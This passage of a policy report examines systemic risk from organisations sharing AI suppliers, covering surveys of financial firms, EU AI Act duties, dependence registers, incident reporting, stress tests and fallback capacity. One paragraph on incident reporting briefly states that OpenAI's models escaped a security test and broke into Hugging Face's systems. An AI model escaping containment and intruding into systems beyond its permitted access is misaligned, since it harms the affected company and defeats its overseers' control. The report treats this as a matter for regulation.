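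The total number of flaws is growing, so even if attackers exploit a steady share of them, there will be more attacks. At that share, attackers would be using about 1,400 of this year's flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of last year's. The true numbers are probably higher, because researchers can count only detected exploitation.

The low percentage is a good reason not to treat every alarming discovery as a disaster. Most flaws never hurt anybody, and as far as anyone knows, EchoLeak didn't either. But a flaw in a particular AI product doesn't necessarily have a 1.4 per cent chance of being exploited. That figure is an average over all kinds of software, including programs that hardly anyone uses, and attackers prefer products with many customers or valuable data.

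The percentage also counts flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that criminals use against 500 hospitals counts the same as one they use against a single hospital. Some of the most damaging incidents don't involve a flaw that would appear in such a count. The thieves who robbed Drift's customers, for example, used valid keys. Suppliers also often fix flaws in their cloud services without adding them to the public catalogue.

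The total matters to defenders as well as the share, because more than 300 new flaws a day is far more than most organisations can check, and nobody knows in advance which few attackers will choose. Repairs can also interrupt services. CyberScoop reports that American policymakers are concerned about outages that seem to result partly from widespread patching of flaws found by AI. In October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Flaws in shared software can therefore lead to outages at many organisations even before anyone attacks it.

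### Who reports attacks and who stays silent

Much of the evidence comes from security companies, which gain when customers are worried. Aim and Noma both sell security for AI systems, so each had a reason to make its discovery sound serious. Their technical findings are still credible because Microsoft and Salesforce, which had the opposite interest, accepted them and changed their products. Bengio and colleagues likewise rely on AI companies' own analyses for evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks. Those companies can see how people misuse their models, but they choose which cases to publish and can't see what attackers do with open models on their own machines.

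Reuters asked 16 security, technology and insurance firms about break-ins in October 2026, and most reported large increases, many between 30 and 100 per cent (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). Kroll's incidents rose by 72 per cent from a year earlier and Booz Allen Hamilton's by 27 per cent, while Sygnia's tripled. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase. Rapid7 had 41 per cent more incidents but no more severe ones, and one of its vice presidents doubted that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. The more modest accounts from these three firms deserve extra weight because they too would profit from alarm.

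The firms' percentages aren't directly comparable either. Some firms compared October with the same month in 2025 and others with the rest of 2026, and some counted attacks while others counted requests for help. As with the complaints about Claude's outages, some of the increase may reflect the firms gaining customers. The survey is reasonable evidence that many firms were busier in October, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI.

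It also shows that organisations can depend on the same people as well as the same software. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June, because its staff had no time left. An organisation may have an emergency contract with a security firm, but an attack on a shared product can make all of that firm's customers call at once. Waymo's remote workers faced the same problem when the traffic lights went out.

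Victims, by contrast, often benefit from staying silent. A company that admits to a break-in may lose customers, face lawsuits and show other criminals where it is weak. Far fewer than 700 organisations have spoken publicly about the Drift theft. Many of those that did were security companies, which may have been better at spotting the theft and whose customers expect an explanation. Their accounts are a poor guide to what happened at small firms with no security staff.

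Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they miss attacks that victims don't disclose and over-represent those involving a famous name or a strange story. Automatic collection can also count an event twice, as the OECD's monitor seems to have done with one outage. Insurance claims could fill some of the gaps, but Trout, Koyejo and colleagues explain in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that most cover for AI agents comes from ordinary policies that don't mention them. An insurer might therefore pay for an attack on an AI agent and record it only as a cyber claim.

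Changes in reporting can look like changes in risk, or hide real ones. If 1,000 organisations suffer an attack each year and 5 per cent report it, a database gains 50 cases. If a new law or a famous incident raises that share to 15 per cent, the database gains 150 cases the next year, although there were no more attacks than before. If attacks doubled while victims became half as likely to report them, the number of new cases would stay the same.

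## Surveys of how far organisations depend on AI suppliers

Before the theft of Drift's tokens, few people could have listed the organisations it would affect. Incident reports identify a supplier's customers only after something has gone wrong. Regulators and researchers also survey organisations about which AI systems they use and who supplies them.

### British banks, insurers and investment firms

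The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate Britain's financial firms, have surveyed them about AI and machine learning four times. The latest edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) came out on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied, of which 105 completed a longer version with questions about AI agents. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, gives more detail on outside suppliers. The table compares these results with the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024):

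| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that replied | 118 | 196 |
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| AI systems that firms rated as high impact | 16% | 7% |
| High-impact systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest suppliers' share of reported cloud suppliers | 73% | 79% |

Firms rated the impact of their own systems. In 2024 the regulators suggested that firms consider factors such as how many customers a system affects and whether its failure could threaten the firm's finances.

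The regulators warn against comparing the years too closely, because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. In 2024, 95 per cent of insurers used AI, compared with 57 per cent of the group that includes exchanges and payment companies. If insurers make up a larger share of respondents one year, the overall rate of AI use can rise even if no firm has changed what it does.

In 2024 firms had bought about the same share of their high-impact systems as of all their systems. In 2026 they had bought 53 per cent of the high-impact ones and, by subtraction, about 38 per cent of the others. High-impact systems bought from outside fell from 5.6 to 3.7 per cent of the total because firms had added so many minor systems. The number of high-impact systems bought from outside still grew, since firms reported more high-impact systems than in 2024 and had bought a larger share of them.

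These percentages mostly describe large firms, so they are a poor guide to what a typical small lender does. Ten firms reported 43 per cent of all the systems, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. The overall figure of 39 per cent would result if those ten firms bought 20 per cent of their systems and the rest bought 53 per cent of theirs, but also if the ten bought 60 per cent and the rest only 23 per cent.

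Of the 105 firms that completed the longer survey, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent used agents with broad autonomy. In 46 per cent of firms, agents could carry out actions within fixed rules, and in 22 per cent they had more freedom but needed a person's approval for certain actions. No more than 9 per cent used agents, or planned to within the coming year, for tasks such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

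In the 2024 survey, 55 per cent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, including 2 per cent in which the AI made decisions entirely on its own. Neither survey measured how often staff overrule a recommendation, so these figures may understate how many decisions AI makes in practice.

### A supplier's share of firms and its share of decisions

In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to list its top three outside suppliers of cloud services, models and data. The three suppliers named most often in each category accounted for 73 per cent of the cloud suppliers listed, 44 per cent of the model suppliers and 33 per cent of the data suppliers. The figure for models was 18 per cent in 2022, so firms' choices of model supplier had become much more alike. These shares count every mention of a supplier equally, regardless of how much the firm uses it.

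A survey from the University of Cambridge has the same limitation. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked financial firms, AI vendors and regulators around the world about their use of AI for the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April. Among the financial firms, 76 per cent used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's, 35 per cent Anthropic's and 15 per cent the Chinese company DeepSeek's. The three largest cloud providers served more than 80 per cent of firms.

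The model figures add up to far more than 100 per cent because many firms use several suppliers. At least 33 per cent of firms must have used both OpenAI and Google (76 + 57 − 100 = 33). Some may keep one as a backup for the other. Others may use OpenAI's model to answer customers and Google's to write software, in which case a failure at either company would stop one of those tasks.

A supplier's share of firms can be far from its share of decisions. In a hypothetical market, ten lenders make 10,000 loan decisions a day. One large lender makes 5,500 and nine small ones make 500 each. Eight of the small lenders use supplier A, but six of them use it only to draft letters and two use it to decide loans. The large lender is supplier B's only customer, and B's model decides all its loans.

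| | Share of lenders that use it | Share of loan decisions that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 80% | 10% |
| Supplier B | 10% | 55% |

A survey of firms would make A look like the main danger, although a mistake in B's model would affect more than five times as many borrowers. How much depends on A also varies with the kind of failure. If one of the two lenders that decide loans with A's model can switch to another model within minutes, an outage at A stops only 500 decisions a day, but an error that nobody notices still affects all 1,000.

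Some of the Cambridge figures suggest that many firms use AI lightly. Just over half the financial firms spent less than $100,000 a year on it, and four of the five most common uses were in the back office. However, 58 per cent were at least testing AI to detect fraud and 54 per cent to judge credit risk, both of which matter a great deal to customers. The headline figures don't show which suppliers' models the firms used for those tasks.

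### Hospitals, public agencies and energy

In the American government's survey, 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI. The supplier they are most likely to share is a records company such as Epic, which may rent its models from another company. As with banks, the percentage of hospitals that use AI doesn't measure how many treatment decisions depend on it.

Garvey and colleagues' survey offers a partial view of public administration, because its respondents included 130 financial regulators. The regulators were well behind the firms they supervise in adopting AI. Nearly half were still exploring AI or had no involvement with it, and 24 per cent used no foundation models. OpenAI's models were used by 48 per cent of regulators, compared with 76 per cent of financial firms, and 46 per cent of regulators used no cloud services. Financial regulators are unusual public bodies, though, because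 they mostly deal with companies rather than making thousands of decisions about individuals, as a benefit office does.

A count of contracts can be more useful than a survey. Unlike percentages from questionnaires, KFF Health News's count of the states that hired Deloitte for their benefit systems shows both who the supplier is and which decisions are affected.

None of these surveys covered electricity companies. They therefore give no idea how many power plants run the same control software.

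### An insurer's study of hidden similarities

On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland published *The AI resilience challenge*, a study of how AI failures could spread between companies. It draws on interviews with 50 experts, 36 of them executives at the insurer, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). The researchers call dependence on one supplier "concentration" and similar failures in separate systems "correlation", which is much the same distinction that Hacker and colleagues draw.

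A company can discover concentration by asking its suppliers enough questions. Correlation may become apparent only when complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits accumulate at different companies, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026). By then, the same wrong decision may have harmed many people.

The study sorts risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The examples in this table are invented:

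| | Losses stay limited | Losses could spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| Cause is clear | A shop's chatbot quotes the wrong price | A cloud region fails |
| Cause is hard to establish | A lender can't explain why its model refused someone | Many lenders' separate models misjudge the same kind of borrower |

Existing insurance can in principle cover the shop's loss. The last kind of failure is the hardest to insure, because nobody can estimate its size or likelihood in advance.

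As an insurer, Zurich has a strong reason to look for shared faults that its customers would miss. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in any year, expects to pay $10 million a year. But if one shared fault causes all the claims, it must pay $1 billion in one year out of 100.

Insurers also have a reason to emphasise these risks, because companies that worry about AI buy more insurance. In a survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, more than 90 per cent of businesses believed they needed cover for AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums to get it. The Zurich study also suggests that especially large losses may need schemes shared between insurers and governments, like those for terrorism and natural disasters. Such schemes may well be needed, but they can leave taxpayers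 to pay part of a loss that insurers would otherwise have to cover or exclude.

The University of St. Gallen's announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), warns that failures could spread across entire industries, but the interviews don't show how likely this is. The researchers didn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. Nearly three quarters of the experts also worked for one company. Colleagues who read the same internal reports will tend to agree, so 36 colleagues provide less evidence than 36 strangers would. The experiments in which models from different companies gave the same wrong answers are much better evidence of correlated errors.

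### What respondents leave out or don't know

Most organisations can name their own suppliers but not the companies those suppliers buy from. A bank that used both Claude and Grok in August 2026 would have listed two suppliers in a survey, and might not have known that both relied on data centres in Memphis. If ten firms name ten different software companies, each company appears to have a tenth of the market, even if all ten rent the same model.

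Survey answers can also be ambiguous about systems that firms build themselves. Garvey and colleagues found that 63 per cent of financial firms used internal workflows built on outside foundation models. Respondents could reasonably describe such a system as either their own or a supplier's. For example, a bank with 100 AI systems might report that it bought 39 and built 61. If 30 of those it built run on a rented model, 69 of its systems depend on an outside supplier.

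Staff may also use AI without permission. An officer at the county benefit office could paste a doctor's letter into a chatbot on her own phone and copy the summary into the claim. The manager who fills in the questionnaire wouldn't know, and no contract would mention it. In the British survey, 94 per cent of the firms that completed the longer version had a policy, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. Having a policy doesn't show that staff follow it. Anonymous surveys of staff would probably measure unauthorised use better than questions to their managers, although some staff would still hide it.

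Managers can't report a dependence that nobody in the firm has noticed. A supplier can add an AI feature to software that a customer has used for years. In 2024, British firms expected "hidden" models inside other products to be one of their fastest-growing risks. Wraight reports that, two years later, 77 per cent of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24 per cent claimed it of systems from outside suppliers. Most relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead.

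These gaps mostly make dependence look smaller than it is. Adoption figures can also overstate it, because a firm that is only trying out a chatbot may say it uses AI. Firms that take AI seriously may also be more willing to complete a long questionnaire about it.

Survey answers about risk are opinions, and they can depend on the respondent's position. Garvey and colleagues found that 43 per cent of regulators were concerned about critical outside suppliers, compared with 23 per cent of AI vendors. Vendors know more about who their customers are, but they have a commercial reason to play down the danger. Among British financial firms, 40 per cent considered dependence on critical suppliers a high or severe concern, and 63 per cent expected it to be one within three years. These figures are good evidence that firms are worried, but they don't show how long a firm could manage without a supplier.

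Surveys would be more useful if they asked how many hours each important service could continue after a particular supplier failed. A firm that has never tried running without that supplier would be guessing, so regulators would need stress tests to check the answers.

### The claim that a few models underlie critical decisions everywhere

In finance, the surveys show that most firms use the same few cloud companies, many use models from OpenAI or Google, and British firms buy more than half of their most important AI systems from outside suppliers. The surveys do not establish that those important systems run on the popular models, or that a few models now underlie critical decisions in every sector.

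The 2024 survey suggests that most of them did not at the time. Foundation models accounted for 17 per cent of AI uses, and firms rated 12 per cent of those as high impact. High-impact uses of foundation models therefore made up about 2 per cent of all AI uses and about one in eight high-impact uses. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. A firm or supplier can train such a model for a single task, such as spotting fraud. Two lenders that bought these models from different companies might not have shared any foundation model.

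That picture is probably out of date. By 2026, 56 per cent of the AI systems that British firms reported were generative, meaning that they produce text, images or code. Such systems usually run on foundation models. Some of them must now influence important decisions, but firms rated only 7 per cent of all their AI systems as high impact, and the largest group was in operations and IT.

Outside finance, there is too little evidence to support the strong claim that many sectors depend on a single model. The hospital survey counts predictive tools, the Cambridge survey covers only one kind of public body, and neither includes power companies. The claim could still be true, because a single model would reach so many sectors through indirect links, which questionnaires are worst at detecting.

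## Policies to find weaknesses: testing, registers of dependence and incident reports

Governments can fill some of the gaps that questionnaires leave. They can make suppliers test their systems, make customers record whom they depend on, collect reports of what goes wrong and rehearse how to respond to a failure.

### Tests of single systems

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants, judging whether people can repay loans and assessing claims for public benefits. A European version of the county benefit office's software would therefore count. *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness against faults and security against attack. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate,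 guard against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to fool the model.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Two law firms, in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and a summary by Cooley, list the new dates:

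| What the duties cover | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 as a new deadline for all high-risk systems meant for public authorities. But the original Act already contained that date, as a final deadline for older systems in public use, so a new benefit system that goes on sale in 2028 should have to comply immediately.

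For other customers, an older system is exempt from the duties unless its supplier substantially changes it. Cooley explains that this exemption covers a whole product type, so a vendor that sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards. A vendor with a flawed but popular product would then have a reason not to redesign it.

The duties for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They are strictest for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its signatories must assign responsibility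 for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Each company assigns these roles only for itself, so none covers weaknesses that rival companies' models share.

Hacker and colleagues object that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor measure of how much depends on it. For example, the BART model in DWP's letter scanner is far too small to reach the threshold, no matter how many agencies use it. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, instead applies its strictest duties to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach but, as Hacker and colleagues point out, still ties systemic risk to the most advanced models.

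In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find legal shortcomings in the Act's duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Testing individual systems is still well worth requiring. Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model when outside tests found problems that the company's own figures had not revealed.

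### How every system can pass while the group stays exposed

Approving each model on its error rate alone does not show whether different models make the same errors. Suppose a regulator gives five suppliers' models the same 10,000 forged documents and approves any model that misses no more than 1 per cent. Each model misses exactly 100, so all five are approved. If their misses are unrelated, almost certainly no document will get past all five. But if they all miss the same 100, a forger who finds one of those documents can use it against every customer of all five suppliers.

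Article 15 doesn't close this gap. It suggests backups as one way to make a system robust, but doesn't require the backup to fail on different cases from the main system, so an office could use a second product built on the same model. The article also mentions faults that arise when a system interacts with other systems, and a regulator could interpret this broadly. But a supplier can't test how its mistakes overlap with a competitor's without access to the competitor's product.

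A regulator could find the overlap by collecting each model's answer to every test case, not just its final score. It could also count how many different attacks would defeat a whole group of models, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did. The experiments on shared mistakes are good evidence that such comparisons would find overlap.

The main objection to a compulsory test is that suppliers would train their models to pass it. The regulator could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, as examination boards do. Suppliers might still learn what kinds of questions to expect, and a good result would show only that a model does well on those kinds.

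### Monitoring who gets rejected everywhere

In hiring, researchers have proposed monitoring real decisions as well as test results. Lichtenberg reports that Bommasani and colleagues want authorities to measure racial disparities job by job, compare outcomes across employers and monitor the risks of relying on a few vendors. They also want independent researchers to have a legal right to obtain vendors' data, similar to the access the Digital Services Act gives to large platforms' data.

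Existing law falls well short of this. In 2021, New York City passed the first law aimed directly at hiring algorithms, which requires employers to have them audited for bias. Bommasani and colleagues found that the city's guidance appears to tell auditors to pool data across jobs and employers, which can hide disparities, as Pymetrics' own analysis did. An audit of one vendor's average results also can't show whether the same people are rejected everywhere.

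Counting a vendor's customers is a cheap way to start. By May 2023, more than 60 per cent of America's 100 largest companies and eight of its ten largest federal agencies used HireVue's algorithms. That shows where to look, but to measure systemic rejection an agency would need a record of each application with:

- a code for the applicant that stays the same across employers and vendors
- the employer, the job and the date
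- the vendor, the version of its model and the date of any stored test results it reused
- the recommendation, and whether the employer then interviewed or hired the person
- the applicant's race and sex, where the applicant chose to state them

With these records, an agency could investigate how far the vendor causes repeated rejections, a question the Pymetrics data left open. Suppose 60 per cent of the people rejected by one employer using vendor A are also rejected by another employer using vendor A, but only 45 per cent are also rejected by a similar employer using vendor B. Weak applicants would tend to do badly with both vendors, so the 15-point difference would suggest that vendor A's method contributes to the repeated rejections. The agency would have to compare similar jobs, because employers that choose the same vendor may also want the same kind of person.

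The strongest objection is that a database of everyone's job rejections could become a blacklist if an employer got hold of it. An independent body could replace names with codes and keep the key away from the agency, which would publish only totals. A sample of employers would probably be enough, provided many people had applied to several of them.

Monitoring wouldn't create any vacancies, so Hedden and Raghavan's argument about fixed numbers of jobs gives a different reason to doubt its value. But such records would help to show whether the same people stay out of work for years.

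### Registers of dependence

The EU's financial supervisors use registers to find out which companies a product depends on, which data on decisions can't show. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to list all their contracts for digital services. For each contract, a firm records the supplier, the type of service and the business functions that depend on it. If a function is critical or important, the firm must also say how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether the firm has an exit plan. Supervisors use the registers to choose which suppliers to supervise directly.

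For critical or important functions, the firm must also list in the register any subcontractor whose failure would threaten the service, and number each one by its place in the supply chain. A bank that buys fraud-detection software may have to list the company that supplies the model and the cloud provider that hosts the model. But the bank depends on its suppliers for those names.

A rented AI model counts as a digital service, but DORA's standard form has no category for AI models among its 19, which include cloud software and data analysis. A supervisor therefore can't simply search for every firm that relies on a particular model.

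Firms have also found the form hard to complete. In a trial in 2024, the EU's financial supervisors collected registers from about 1,000 firms and ran 116 checks on their quality. Only 6.5 per cent passed every check, though half of the rest failed fewer than five. The checks tested whether entries were complete and consistent, so a register could pass them all while leaving out a subcontractor the firm didn't know about.

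DORA covers only finance. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that heavy reliance on a small cluster of suppliers adds to the risks of public authorities as well as private firms. A register across sectors would need a few more facts than DORA's form collects. The county benefit office's entry might look like this:

| What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Service and volume | Disability claims, 200 a day |
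| Model and version | The supplier's model, April version |
| Where the model runs | Cloud company and region |
| Time the service can continue without it | Two days, last tested in March |
| Backup | A second product, with its own model and cloud region |

Every sector would have to use the same codes for suppliers. If a hospital wrote "Google", a bank wrote "Vertex AI" and the benefit office gave only the name of its software company, a computer would count three suppliers where there might be one.

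Small organisations would object to the work of keeping a register up to date, especially as suppliers replace models within months, but suppliers could do much of it for them. If 1,000 offices use the same product, its supplier could file one entry naming the model and cloud service it runs on, and update that entry when either changes. Each office would then have to record only what it uses the product for and how long it can manage without it. Governments could also limit the register to services whose failure would cause serious harm.

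The more serious objection is that an attacker could use the register to choose which supplier to hit. Cen and colleagues mapped links among 4,520 organisations from public information, so keeping the register secret wouldn't hide everything. But a list of services that can't last a day without a supplier would be far more useful to an attacker than that public information. Each sector's regulator could keep the full entries for its own sector and send a central office only totals for each supplier. Someone who broke into the central office's records would then learn that a supplier is important, but not which hospitals have no backup. In an emergency, officials would have to ask each regulator for the details, but that inconvenience seems worth accepting.

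### Incident reports in the EU and the United States

A register shows who could be affected by a fault, but somebody still has to report the fault. The EU has several reporting duties with different triggers, while the United States has a patchwork of narrower ones:

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The supplier | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 after a death, or two for critical infrastructure |
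| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| DORA | The financial firm | A major digital incident | Four hours after classifying it as major, and no later than a day after discovery |
| American federal banking rule | The bank | A computer incident that seriously disrupts its services | 36 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or one if lives are in immediate danger |

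According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, suppliers of high-risk systems must report incidents to a national authority, which can then investigate. The training company AI CERTs lists the deadlines for these reports. The European Commission expected this duty to begin in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, whose main rules now start later, so it will probably bind few suppliers before December 2027.

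The American banking rule suits shared dependence in requiring a technology company that serves banks to warn those affected if an incident is likely to disrupt its services for four hours or more. California's law is closer to the AI Act's duty for developers, but it concentrates on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a model that wrongly refused thousands of benefit claims would not normally trigger it.

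Reports about one faulty model could also go to different authorities. Orrick notes that the EU's AI Office will receive reports from suppliers that it alone supervises, including companies that build a product on their own model. If 20 software companies build hiring tools on somebody else's model, their reports will usually go to national authorities. Officials in several countries might each investigate a single product without realising that all the products use the same model.

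Common definitions would let those officials combine their reports. Suppose each of 200 benefit offices normally finds about ten wrong refusals a month, and a faulty model update adds two at each office. An office that finds 12 has no reason for alarm, because a monthly count of about ten often varies by three. But the total across all the offices rises from 2,000 to 2,400, far more than the normal variation of about 45. The fault would be obvious if every office counted wrong refusals the same way and named the model and its version. The European Commission says it wants its reports to fit the OECD's common framework for AI incidents.

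A second gap concerns events that do little harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into part of the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one for future incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police probably would not have counted as a serious incident, since the police website marked it as spam. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) argues that companies need to record such events too.

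Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes that could have caused an accident. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar system for AI could accept reports from an engineer who found a hidden instruction before a model acted on it, or from a benefits officer who caught a run of similar errors.

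Companies may object that lawyers and competitors could use the reports against them, and regulators may fear receiving too many trivial ones. Keeping near-miss reports confidential would address much of the companies' concern about them, though serious harm should still lead to an open investigation. A short form with fixed categories would let a computer sort most reports. Reporting still can't reveal faults that nobody has noticed.

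### The Bank of England's stress tests

Supervisors can look for some weaknesses before an incident happens. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes exercises in which financial firms work out how they would respond to a disruption and how it might spread. The 2026 test concerns the loss of a cloud provider and other suppliers, and the Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027. The test complements an October 2026 simulation in which the industry rehearsed a disruption at a global cloud company.

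*Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the 2027 test will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models, to examine how firms and the whole sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore services. In a separate exercise in December 2026, financial authorities are due to rehearse how they would coordinate if several such incidents happened at once. In the regulators' latest research, 88 per cent of firms expected the hacking abilities of these models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. An attack that uses AI is a different problem from the loss of an AI supplier, so firms could do well in a test of one and still be unprepared for the other.

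Earlier exercises suggest that firms learn from such tests. In 2022 the Bank asked firms to imagine that the data behind retail payments had become unreliable. It found that firms need to plan ways to reduce the harm, such as giving customers credit, as well as another way to make payments. A benefit office could likewise make emergency payments while it catches up on claims.

Participation is voluntary, however, and the Bank invites the most important firms in rotation. Firms also estimate many of the effects themselves, so an optimistic firm can look better prepared than a careful one. Supervisors could check some of these estimates by having firms switch off a service for an hour.

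In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says the Bank is also working with foreign counterparts to prepare simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets. Breeden wants to know when such agents would all buy or sell together and make a crisis worse. The work could also explore whether changing the agents' goals would prevent this.

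In a simple simulation, researchers could give the same bad news to 100 trading agents and count how many sell. They could then repeat it with agents built on several models, or with different instructions. This would measure how similarly AI traders behave, which Meng and Chen had to estimate for their model. But real firms keep their agents' instructions private, so agents in a laboratory may behave more or less alike than those in the market.

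Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that AI is one of the subjects the Bank is still considering for its next system-wide exercise, which would examine how a shock spreads across banks, insurers and investment funds.

### A three-day test without one model supplier

All these exercises concern finance, but a popular model may also serve hospitals, power companies and benefit offices. A test across sectors could remove access to one supplier's models for three days. The organisers would use registers to choose the supplier and to find the services that rely on it, including those that use it through another company's product.

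On the first morning, participants would lose access to the model for low-risk work such as drafting letters. In places such as hospitals, where a real interruption could hurt someone, staff would work through copies of old cases while the live system kept running. On the second day, participants could switch to their backups, but the organisers would limit each backup supplier to its actual spare capacity. On the third day, the original model would return, and the organisers would plant an error in the copied cases to see whether staff noticed it while rushing to catch up.

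Testing the sectors together matters because each could pass a test alone and still fail when the others need the same backup. Suppose a bank, a hospital, a power company and a benefit office all name the same backup supplier, which can spare 50,000 requests an hour. Each needs 30,000, so each would pass alone. If all four switched to the supplier at once, they would need 120,000, and more than half of their requests would fail.

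The test should measure the recovery as well as the outage. If the benefit office receives 200 claims a day and can process only 60 by hand, it will have 420 waiting after three days. If staff can process 240 a day once the model is back, they will need nearly 11 working days to clear the backlog while new claims keep arriving. The organisers should also check a sample of the claims that staff decided by hand, since a fast recovery is of little use if many of the decisions are wrong.

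Such a test would be expensive, and its results would be as attractive to an attacker as a register. The organisers could start with one region and a handful of services, give each participant its own results and publish only general findings. They would also need authority that no financial regulator has. The Bank of England already invites organisations it doesn't regulate to join its tests as observers and advisers, but it can't require a hospital or a benefit office to take part. A government's emergency-planning office would be better placed to run the test, and each sector's regulators could use their own powers to make the important organisations join.

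## Policies to limit damage: fallbacks, variety, supervision of suppliers and liability

Registers and stress tests can show that a benefit office would struggle without its AI model, but the office also needs a fallback, which is a tested way to keep deciding claims when the model fails or staff can't trust it.

### A fallback for 10,000 claims a day

A hypothetical large benefit office receives 10,000 claims a day and decides them all with AI, but its staff could decide only 1,500 a day by hand. In a three-day outage, they would decide 4,500 of the 30,000 claims that arrive, leaving 25,500 waiting. If the office can decide 12,000 claims a day once the AI is working again, 2,000 more than arrive, it would take nearly 13 days to clear the backlog.

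If staff take the claims in the order they arrived, nobody waits much more than two and a half extra days, but more than 150,000 people wait longer than usual before the queue clears. If staff take the newest claims first, some of the earliest applicants wait nearly 16 days.

Doubling the number of claims that staff can decide by hand would shorten the recovery from nearly 13 days to ten and a half. Doubling the spare capacity after the outage, to 4,000 claims a day, would shorten it to just over six. Spare capacity is probably cheaper too, since the office would need overtime and extra computing for a week instead of additional permanent staff.

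Neither change helps a claimant who can't pay the rent tomorrow. If 1,000 of each day's claims come from people with no other income, 1,500 manual decisions a day are enough to cover them all. But staff need to be able to identify those claims without the AI, which could be done by adding a box to the form.

The 1,500 decisions also depend on staff who may be gone in two years. Suppose the office has 100 officers, each of whom can decide 100 claims a day with AI or 15 without it. If a better model lets the office manage with 60 officers, they can decide only 900 claims a day without AI, fewer than the number of urgent claims. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control", and describes the same temptation to save money at a bank whose chatbot answers most customers. The bank's fallback is its call centre, which each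 round of savings weakens even though no one has decided to abolish it.

Skills can fade even if the staff stay. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. The doctors detected precancerous growths in 28 per cent of them before the centres introduced AI and in 22 per cent afterwards. The two groups of patients were different, so AI may not explain the whole drop, but the result is a good reason for staff to practise working without it.

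The office in this example has more than enough spare capacity for its officers to practise working without AI. If each does so one day a month, the office decides 8,500 fewer claims a month, about 4 per cent of its total. Managers can also compare the 1,500 decisions officers make on those days with the model's answers to the same claims, which might reveal a mistake that nobody had noticed.

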